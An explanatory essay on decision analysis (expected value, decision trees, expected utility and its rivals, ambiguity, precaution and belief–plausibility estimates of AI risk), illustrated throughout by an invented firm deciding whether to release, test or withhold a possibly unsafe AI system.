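# Expected value and decision trees in assessing the risks of AI and other high-stakes technologies

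## How a decision tree turns probabilities into a choice

Decision analysis is the practice of comparing the options in an uncertain choice by writing down what might follow from each, how probable it is and how much it matters. Two tools do most of the arithmetic. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in order, which an analyst solves by working back from the outcomes. (Machine-learning researchers use "decision tree" for a kind of classifier, which is a different thing.)

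Decision analysis has its roots in the early eighteenth century, but it stayed almost purely academic until computers, systems analysis and operations research arrived after the Second World War, according to McNamee and Celona's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2008). Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, named the field in the 1960s. Oil companies and drug makers adopted it for large investments, and analysts have since applied the same arithmetic to hurricanes, particle colliders, nuclear reactors, spacecraft and AI systems.

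### Risk and probability

Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years it gave up and advised each author to explain their own usage, as Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. Engineers often start from the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, where Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that anyone analysing the risk of a course of action has to say what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

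That definition rules out the popular shorthand "risk is probability times consequence". An expected value can be computed from a risk, but the computation loses information. It makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, and Kaplan and Garrick thought these were plainly different risks. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives students both the product, in units such as euros per year, and the more general definition of risk as a set of scenarios. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition because a risk-averse decision maker puts more weight on the extremes than an average does.

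Probability can mean a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, how confident the evidence entitles someone to be about an event that may happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick kept both ideas, but reserved the word "probability" for degrees of belief and used frequencies to calibrate them. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence you have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. You can then use the same number for a horse race or a reactor accident when you are equally confident about the outcome. Kaplan and Garrick disagreed with people who refuse to use probability when data are scarce, because they thought that was exactly the situation it is meant for.

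A 2% chance that a product is dangerous might mean that each product made this way independently has a 2% chance of being dangerous, or that the maker is 98% sure the whole method is sound and every product is dangerous if it isn't. The expected value for a single product is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of dangerous products in fifty, which is one. But in the first case there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty is dangerous, while in the second there is a 98% chance that none is and a 2% chance that all are. The second case describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in the world.

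### Expected value, variance and utility

If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and value *xᵢ*, the expected value is E = Σ *pᵢxᵢ*. The variance, Σ *pᵢ*(*xᵢ* − E)², is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances between the outcomes and E. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the outcomes and roughly measures how far they spread.

The values need not be money. They can be utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each outcome matters to the person or organization deciding. Utility need not be proportional to money or lives. For example, losing $10 million may be more than ten times as bad as losing $1 million for a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt. McNamee and Celona consider expected monetary value good enough for most business decisions, where the stakes are small relative to the whole company, and use utilities when the stakes are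 larger. Paté-Cornell adds that when an AI system recommends or makes such decisions, its attitude to risk has to match that of the person it is acting for.

Engineers use two other kinds of tree, neither of which includes choices. An event tree runs forward from one initiating event, such as a burst pipe, through the successes and failures that may follow. A fault tree runs backward from one failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both can supply probabilities for a decision tree, and reactor engineers combine event trees and fault trees to estimate how often accidents will happen.

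### A worked example

Suppose a firm has built an AI system and can release it now, test it first, or withhold it. Withholding it is worth 0. Releasing it is worth +100 if it is safe and −3,000 if it is unsafe, and the firm estimates a 2% chance that it is unsafe. A test costs 5, catches 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars if the firm is content to maximise expected money.

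```
withhold ------------------------------------------       0
release now ---+-- safe (98%) ---------------------     100
               +-- unsafe (2%) --------------------  -3,000
test (cost 5) -+-- pass: release or withhold?
               +-- flag: release or withhold?
```

The analyst solves the tree from right to left, calculating the expected value of the branches at each chance event and keeping only the best option at each choice.

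The branch for releasing now is easy to calculate. The firm has a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of losing 3,000, so the expected value is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 38, although no single release yields that amount. The variance is 0.98 × (100 − 38)² + 0.02 × (−3,000 − 38)² = 188,356, so the standard deviation is 434, more than eleven times the expected value.

The test branch needs one more step. The firm knows how often unsafe systems pass, but to decide what to do after a pass it needs to know how often systems that pass are unsafe. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

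P(unsafe, given a pass) = P(pass, given unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

It is easiest to follow with counts. Take 10,000 systems like this one:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 8,840 | 1,160 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,840 that pass, 20 are unsafe, so a pass cuts the chance of an unsafe system from 2% to about 0.23%. Of the 1,160 that the test flags, 180 are unsafe, so a flag raises the chance to about 15.5%. A flagged system is therefore still probably safe, because safe systems outnumber unsafe ones 49 to 1 before testing. This surprises many people, since the test is right 90% of the time. McNamee and Celona make the same point with measles. If 95% of patients with measles and 10% of those without have spots, then in an epidemic where 20% of patients have measles, a patient with spots has a 70% chance of having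 it. In a city with no recent cases, the chance is much lower. They advise estimating the starting probability and the reliability of the test separately, because people who guess the combined figure tend to confuse the two.

If the system passes the test, releasing it has an expected value of about 93, which is better than withholding it. If the test flags the system, the expected value of release is 0.845 × 100 − 0.155 × 3,000, or about −381, so the firm should withhold it even though it is probably safe. The system passes 88.4% of the time, so releasing only after a pass has an expected value of 0.884 × 93 = 82.2, or 77.2 after subtracting the cost of the test, with a standard deviation of about 142. Compared with releasing now, testing first doubles the expected value and cuts the standard deviation by two thirds.

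Information can increase both expected profit and the chance of a loss. A 1967 paper by Howard, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), works through the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Learning the rivals' bid doubles the company's expected profit but raises its chance of a loss from zero to one in sixteen. The company can now make more on average by bidding just under its rivals, but that bid sometimes turns out to be below its own costs.

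The best policy can also end badly. In the release example, there is a 0.2% chance that the firm tests, gets a pass and loses 3,000 anyway, while a firm that skips the test avoids the loss 98% of the time. Howard warned, in a profile by Stanford Engineering, that you cannot tell from a good or bad result whether the decision was good. This makes it hard to learn from experience when harms are rare, because a long run of untested releases that went well is about what one would expect whether or not testing was worthwhile.

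### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The 2% figure is uncertain, so it is often useful to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the choice. Releasing now and withholding have the same expected value when 100 × (1 − *p*) = 3,000 × *p*, which gives a break-even probability of *p* = 100/3,100, or about 3.2%. Two people who put the chance at 0.5% and 3% would both release rather than withhold, so they don't need to agree on the probability to choose between those two options.

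But 2% and 3.2% are close together, and for a new technology hardly anyone could justify one estimate over the other. If release and withholding were the only options, the tree's answer would be fragile. Adding the test makes the answer much less sensitive to the estimate. If the system has a chance *p* of being unsafe, releasing now is worth 100 − 3,100*p* and releasing only after a pass is worth 85 − 390*p*. Testing is the best of the three options for any *p* between about 0.55% and 21.8%, a fortyfold range.

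| Chance unsafe | Loss if unsafe | Release now | Release only after a pass | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96.9 | 84.6 | Release now |
| 1% | 3,000 | 69.0 | 81.1 | Test |
| 2% | 3,000 | 38.0 | 77.2 | Test |
| 5% | 3,000 | −55.0 | 65.5 | Test |
| 25% | 3,000 | −675.0 | −12.5 | Withhold |
| 2% | 300 | 92.0 | 82.6 | Release now |
| 2% | 30,000 | −502.0 | 23.2 | Test |
| 2% | 100,000 | −1,902.0 | −116.8 | Withhold |

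Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs like this to see when the preferred option switches. Here it suggests that the firm should worry more about the size of the loss than about the exact probability. At a 2% chance, testing stays best for losses between roughly 820 and 41,600. That range is also wide, but a loss fourteen times the assumed 3,000 is enough to make withholding best, and estimates of a catastrophe can easily differ by more than that. The quality of the test matters little by comparison, since its catch rate could drop from 90% to about 25% before releasing untested became just as good.

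The same tree gives the value of information, which is how much the expected value of a decision rises if something can be learned before choosing. Before its cost, the test is worth 82.2 − 38 = 44.2. All of this comes from the flag branch, the only place where the result changes what the firm does: an 11.6% chance of avoiding an expected loss of 381. A perfect test would let the firm release the 98% of systems that are safe and withhold the rest, for an expected value of 98, so perfect information is worth 98 − 38 = 60. No test of any kind is worth more than that to this firm. (The subtraction works for someone maximising expected value. A risk-averse firm would have to look for the price at which it no longer cared whether it bought the information.)

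Information that could not change the decision has no value. If the chance of an unsafe system were below about 0.4%, even a flagged system would be worth releasing, so the test would be a waste of 5. In the bidding problem, Howard found that knowing the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own costs.

The best choice can also depend on whether the uncertainties move together, which is easy to miss because a simple tree has no separate number for it. McNamee and Celona describe an instrument maker bidding against a single rival. When the firm treated its own costs and the rival's bid as independent, its best bid was $500,000, with an expected profit of $65,000. When its staff allowed for the rival's bid rising and falling with the firm's costs, the expected profit from that bid fell to $18,800, and the best bid became $700,000. The same problem arises with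 safety tests. If the firm in the release example ran a second test with independent errors, two passes would reduce the chance of an unsafe system to about 0.025%. If the second test made the same errors as the first, the chance would stay at 0.23% because the second pass would add no evidence.

### What the tree leaves out

A tree contains only the branches that someone thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants, objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so no analysis can cover it all. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same limitation applies to any alternative to building reactors, so it cannot by itself favour one option. They proposed adding an "other" scenario for everything not on the list and using Bayes' theorem to estimate its probability, based mainly on the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened yet. TU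 Delft's current course text, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, still teaches the extra scenario.

This is better than leaving the gap blank, but it helps least where the worry is greatest. A few years without an unforeseen accident say little about a new technology, and the method gives no way to value the consequences of a scenario that nobody can describe. The gap is also usually larger for releasing a system than for withholding it, because release leaves more room for surprises. In the release example, suppose a further harm, also with a loss of 3,000, that the test cannot detect. If its probability is 1%, the value of testing and releasing after a pass falls from 77.2 to about 50. If its probability is above roughly 2.8%, withholding becomes the best option. The conclusion that looked robust across a fortyfold range of *p* therefore depends on a small probability that the original tree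 set to zero by default.

A decision tree can omit options as well as outcomes. Kaplan observed that decision theory helps choose the best option from a given set but doesn't explain how to generate that set. The firm might do better by limiting the release to a few hundred users, an option the tree leaves out.

If the −3,000 stands for deaths, lost money and damaged trust, someone has already decided how much of one is worth how much of another. McNamee and Celona consider this manageable in business, where intangibles seldom alter the choice, and much harder in social decisions that trade money against human life. Kaplan pointed out that the parties to a public decision have different utilities because it affects their interests differently. There may therefore be no single correct number to put at the end of the branch. Running the tree separately with each party's values at least shows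 where they disagree, and sometimes that they would all choose the same option anyway.

Some of those parties may have no say in the decision. Suppose that an unsafe system would cause a total loss of 3,000, but the firm would bear only 500 of it and strangers would bear the rest. If the firm counts only its own losses, releasing now is worth 88 and testing first is worth 82.2, so it would skip the test. Including everyone's losses in the tree corrects the calculation but doesn't address whether the strangers consent to the risk. In an essay in the collection that Howard and Matheson edited, Howard accepts that a person may rationally swallow a pill with a one-in-10,000 chance of death for a large enough payment. But he denies that anyone may impose a large risk on somebody else without their agreement, whatever the expected benefits. He proposed limiting the risk of death that one person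 may impose on another. A court could stop anyone who exceeded the limit, unless they could show that they had insurance to cover the damages, with the amount based on how the people at risk valued their own lives.

Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. Howard objected that the best mix for the person drawing the decision tree may be one that the people affected by the decision would refuse.

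## The theory of expected utility and its rivals when probabilities are unknown

The usual method of solving a decision tree assumes that the option with the highest expected value is best. The two main arguments for this assumption are based on what happens to people who face the same kind of choice many times and on what makes preferences consistent.

### The long run

Suppose a fair coin pays you £1 if it lands heads, and each toss costs you 40p. The expected gain is 10p a toss. If you play 1,000 times, the chance of getting between 45% and 55% heads is about 99.9%, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, so you are almost certain to finish between £50 and £150 ahead. By the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent trials of the same gamble is very likely to be close to the expected value. Someone who keeps picking options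 with lower expected values will almost certainly end up worse off. This also holds when the choices differ from one another, as long as they are independent and their probabilities and utilities are not too extreme.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* raises several objections to the argument that maximizing expected utility is a good policy in the long run. People make many important decisions only once or a few times. The trials may not be independent, since a failed course of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria and make the next course more likely to fail. And a prize may be worth less to someone who has already won a lot. A regulator overseeing thousands of small, unrelated products can reasonably rely on long-run averages, but it is much less clear why they should matter to someone deciding whether to take a single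 risk that would affect everyone.

A loss can also end the series. Schwarz imagines a startup with a 20% chance of returning ten times your investment and an 80% chance of returning nothing, so that on average you double your money. If you put everything you own into such a startup ten times in a row, your expected wealth is 1,024 times what you started with, but the chance that you have anything left is about one in ten million. An investor who instead puts a fresh £100,000 into a new startup each year faces the same odds each time, but her losses don't stop her from playing again. After ten years she has an 89% chance of at least matching the £1 million she would have had by leaving the money in a bank without interest. If a loss of 3,000 would close the firm in the release example, always releasing untested systems would more likely than not have closed it by the thirty-fifth release.

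### Consistent preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered an argument in 1944 that needs no repetition. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning any outcomes with probabilities attached, and assumed four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to the theory, states them roughly as follows:

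- Completeness: of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Independence: you like A at least as much as B if and only if you like a chance *p* of A at least as much as the same chance of B, when both come with the same lottery C the rest of the time.

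The argument from these axioms to expected utility starts with the best and worst possible outcomes. By continuity, any outcome in between is as good to you as some lottery between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery can serve as the utility of the outcome in between. In the release example, the best outcome is a gain of 100 and the worst is a loss of 3,000. If the firm is indifferent between withholding the system and a lottery with a 99% chance of the gain and a 1% chance of the loss, then withholding has a utility of 0.99.

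In any lottery that gives outcome *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, independence lets you swap each outcome for its equivalent lottery without making the whole better or worse. After all the swaps, the only prizes left are the best and worst outcomes, and the overall chance of the best one is Σ *pᵢu*(*xᵢ*). This step assumes that you care only about the overall chances, not about how many stages the lottery has. You prefer a higher chance of the best outcome, so you rank lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

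For the firm just described, releasing now has a utility of 0.98, because it carries a 98% chance of the best outcome. Withholding has a utility of 0.99, so the firm prefers withholding to releasing, even though release has an expected monetary gain of 38. A firm whose utility rose in proportion to money would give withholding a utility of about 0.968 and prefer to release. Both firms satisfy the axioms. The theorem therefore supports maximising expected utility on some scale, but it gives no reason to maximise expected money or expected lives saved unless the decision maker's utilities rise in proportion to them.

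The usual defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can end up paying for nothing. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. You start with C, pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. You now have C again and are three pence poorer. Schwarz points out that this simple version fails if you foresee the whole sequence, because you would take B and refuse the next swap. But a trader can rearrange the offers so that even someone with perfect foresight pays a penny for an outcome they could have had for free.

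Completeness is harder to defend. A person may have no preference between a career in the army and one as a priest, and still have none after the army raises its pay slightly. If they had been exactly indifferent before, the raise would have made them prefer the army. Many people may compare deaths and money in this way, in which case no single utility scale represents their preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. If you would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, by Savage's definition you consider rain more likely. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a longer list of axioms behaves as if they had exactly one set of probabilities and used it to maximise expected utility. One of these axioms is the sure-thing principle,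 which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result whenever an event fails to occur, your preference between them should depend only on their results when it does occur.

Savage's proof requires some odd acts, including, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one such act would bring bliss for everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. A bigger limitation for risk analysis is that the axioms test only whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Two people can satisfy all the axioms even if one puts the chance that a system is unsafe at 0.1% and the other puts it at 25%.

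### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that no utility scale can explain. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Option D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, since an 11% chance of winning is hardly better than a 10% chance and the prize in A is five times as large. But most also prefer D to C, because D makes them rich for certain. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Then the two preferences imply:

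A over B: 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1)

D over C: *u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5)

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. The table shows that A is identical to C on the last eleven tickets, and B to D. The two choices differ only in the prize on tickets 1 to 89. Within each choice, both options give the same prize on those tickets, so under independence that prize should not affect which option is preferred.

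One way to reconcile these choices with expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing with option C probably hurts more than winning nothing with option A, because you gave up a guaranteed million. If "nothing, plus regret" counts as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. But if analysts can add feelings to the outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, they can make almost any choice fit the theory, which then rules out very little.

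The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the common pattern as it stands. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she objects that expected utility theory does not allow for caring about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome. For example, two people might both prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it just as much as the first but doesn't want to risk going without. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by assigning the second cup less value than the first.

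It also gives strange results when used to explain all caution in this way. Someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, at any level of wealth, would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, according to work by the economist Matthew Rabin reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function *r* for how much weight a person gives to the better outcomes. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the formula is:

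REU = *u*(*x₁*) + Σ *r*(*pᵢ* + … + *pₙ*) × [*u*(*xᵢ*) − *u*(*xᵢ₋₁*)], summing from *i* = 2 to *n*

You start with the worst outcome, since you are sure of getting at least that much, and add each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², small chances of a good result count for less than their probability.

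Suppose that winning 1 million has a utility of 1 and winning 5 million a utility of 2. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², option A is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and B is worth 0.0121, while C is worth 0.9801 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.9901 and D is worth 1. This gives the common pattern of preferring A to B and D to C. In the firm's release decision, with money standing in for utility, the same function lowers the value of releasing now from 38 to about −23, but lowers the value of testing first only from 77 to about 61.

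The most widely discussed objection is that people who choose this way may not carry out their own plans. Suppose you have an 89% chance of winning 1 million, and otherwise you choose between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Planning to take the safe million is the same as option D and planning to gamble is the same as option C, so you plan to take the safe million. But if you reach the choice, the safe million is worth 1 to you and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so you gamble and break a plan that you had good reason to make by your own standards.

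Working back from the outcomes of a decision tree is sure to find the best overall plan only if independence holds. Without it, the best option at a later point may not belong to the best plan. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has criticised Buchak's theory for giving up a useful way to simplify decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this and related arguments do not show that rationality requires maximising expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) object in *Risk writ large* that Buchak's theory should apply to all of a person's prospects together, and that on one natural way of setting up Allais's gambles at that scale, it makes the person risk-seeking.

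The objection about plans is strongest for an organisation that makes a long series of linked decisions and needs its staff to carry them out. It is weaker for a single irreversible choice, because no later decision follows.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's tickets have known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, attacked Savage's theory with an example where some probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of one ball drawn from it.

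Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), found that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know: 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. But preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No set of probabilities fits both choices, whatever the utilities.

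Ellsberg collected most of these answers informally, though he cited an experiment by John Chipman with similar results. The example was powerful because many people stood by their choices after they understood the conflict, including some who had been committed to the axioms. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. Others, such as Paul Samuelson, said they would follow the axioms even in this case. Ellsberg concluded that people care about ambiguity as well as how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. He expected it to matter much more for the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent than for dice.

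### Choosing with a range of probabilities

One response to ambiguity is to consider every probability distribution that fits what you know, rather than choosing one. In the urn example, red has a chance of 1/3 in every distribution, and black's chance can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each option then has a range of expected utilities, and you need a rule for comparing the ranges.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If winning has a utility of 1, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", which matches the common choices. Their axioms for the rule keep independence only for mixtures with an option that gives the same result in every state, and add a condition that favours hedging. For example, if you are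 indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, tossing a coin to decide between them, which gives you a definite 1/3 chance of winning, must be at least as good. Anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

Under minimax regret, a different rule that Savage discussed in 1954, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances.

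Suppose the firm in the release example can say only that the chance of an unsafe system is somewhere between 0.1% and 25%. Its three options then compare as follows, where testing means releasing only after a pass:

| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 25% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 96.9 | −675.0 | −675.0 | 675.0 |
| Test | 84.6 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 12.5 |
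| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9 |

A firm that follows the worst-case rule withholds the system, and a firm that minimises regret tests it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the worst-case rule with a stricter one, by which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Here no option beats any other, so the stricter rule does not determine what the firm should do.

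By withholding, the firm avoids an expected loss of 12.5 if the chance is 25%, but gives up an expected gain of about 85 if it is 0.1%. Nothing between the two ends of the range affects its choice. The firm would withhold even if ten good studies put the chance at 0.1% and one poor study put it at 25%, just as it would if the evidence were reversed. But if the top of the range were 20% instead of 25%, the worst case for testing would be a gain of 7, so the same rule would favour testing. The decision therefore depends on the top of the range, which is probably the number the firm can justify least.

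Ellsberg saw this problem and proposed a compromise. He thought that choosing by the worst case alone would throw away probability judgments backed by real evidence. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected utility under your best estimate and the lowest expected utility under any reasonable estimate. The more confident you are in your best estimate, the more weight it gets. If the firm's best estimate is 2%, testing has an expected utility of 77.2 under that estimate and −12.5 under the worst reasonable one, so it beats withholding as long as the best estimate gets more than about 14% of the weight.

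A follower of Savage would object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. Ellsberg answered that when you know your estimate rests on little evidence, it is sensible to prefer options that don't depend on it much. They disagree about whether confidence in a probability should matter in addition to the probability itself, and neither side can settle this by appealing to axioms that the other rejects.

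Minimax regret uses more of the table, but its answer can change when a new option appears, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the firm could also drop the system and sell safety advice instead, which would be worth −50 if the chance of an unsafe system were 0.1% and 90 if it were 25%. The largest regret from testing rises to 102.5, because at 25% the firm could have made 90 instead of losing 12.5. The largest regret from withholding stays at 96.9, and from selling advice it is 146.9. Adding the option to sell advice therefore changes the firm's best choice under minimax regret from testing to withholding.

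### Precaution and robustness

The precautionary principle brings similar ideas into law and policy. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with maximising expected value, since a harm can be worth preventing long before anyone is sure it will happen. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe. In the release example, the firm would have to withhold the system until it could produce such evidence.

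The strong version works best when one option is clearly safe. If the system would diagnose a deadly disease, withholding it also has a bad worst case, and a rule against taking serious risks would forbid both using it and withholding it. Ellsberg noticed that such cautious rules tend to favour whatever people already do. The risks of a familiar practice look well understood, sometimes because people have overlooked them, while the uncertainties of an innovation are obvious. The rule may therefore keep a dangerous practice going because its dangers are familiar.

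Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts simulate each option under very many possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, then try to improve it. They look for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in few of them. Suppose the firm calls an option acceptable if its expected value is within 15 of the best available. Releasing now is acceptable only if the chance of an unsafe system is below about 1.1%, and withholding only if that chance is above about 18%. Testing is acceptable from 0 to about 25.6%.

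The firm can use this result without agreeing on a probability, but someone had to choose the margin of 15 and which futures to simulate. If analysts count the futures in which an option succeeds, they treat the simulated futures as equally likely and so rely on probabilities that no one has defended. Analysts can more safely use the method to find out which assumptions matter than to avoid making judgments about them.

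### Belief and plausibility in AI risk

The same problem arises when experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that ignorance dominates this question and that a single probability does not show this. The paper recommends reporting two numbers alongside it, taken from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

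In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among the six sides, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides have no star, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it would close if you saw them.

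Lohn represents the evidence about a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N). The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, so a policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell them apart. In the first case, the expert has all the relevant information and it points to a one-in-four chance, so belief and plausibility are also 0.25. In the second, the expert knows almost nothing, so belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997.

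The same arithmetic might explain part of the disagreement among experts. Two groups in one study gave probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, and Lohn shows that both could have the same belief of 0.0005 if they differed enough about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked those experts for the additional numbers needed to check this.

However, the probability of 0.25 for the second triplet rests on very little evidence. It comes from the ratio of 0.001 to 0.003, so it would rise to 0.5 if the evidence against a catastrophe were 0.001 instead of 0.003. It also depends on how Lohn converts a triplet into a probability. Someone who split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would get 0.25 for the first triplet, 0.499 for the second, and 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die.

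When experts' opinions are combined, the result depends on how the rest of each opinion is interpreted and which rule is used. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, while another treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities. The main argument for using belief and plausibility is that they help people describe and communicate what they know.

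A Bayesian, meaning someone who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, would reply that describing the evidence doesn't settle what the firm should do. Suppose the evidence about the firm's system is [0.001, 0.049, 0.95]. The belief that it is unsafe is 0.1%, the probability is 2% and the plausibility is about 95%. The firm would release the system untested if it put the belief into its decision tree, test it if it used the probability, and withhold it if it used the plausibility. It therefore needs a rule for weighing the three numbers against each other. One simple rule is to add a fixed share of the ignorance to the belief. The firm should then test if that share is between about 0.5% and 23%, and withhold if it is higher. But choosing the share amounts to choosing a single probability, which the extra numbers were meant to avoid.

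A Bayesian can still use Lohn's distinction, because it affects how much they could gain from learning more. With [0.25, 0.75, 0] there is nothing left to learn, and the only question is whether to accept a one-in-four risk. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] almost any serious investigation could move the probability a long way in either direction, so it may be worth putting substantial effort into investigating before choosing.

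## Variance, ruin and small chances of enormous losses

Even when you know every probability exactly, an expected value can be a poor guide if much of it comes from rare, extreme outcomes. The oldest example is a coin game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713.

### The St Petersburg game

You toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. In the standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, you win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, and $2ⁿ if it happens on toss *n*. The chance of a first head on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

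½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

The infinite expected value comes from prizes that no casino could pay. If the casino can pay at most $2²⁰, about a million dollars, the game has an expected value of $21. If it can pay about a trillion, the expected value is $41, and more than half of that comes from prizes that each have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being won.

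In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money rises with its logarithm, so that doubling your wealth is worth the same whether you are rich or poor. The expected utility of the game is then Σ (1/2ⁿ) × *n* ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4. For a player with no other wealth, the game is worth as much as $4 for certain.

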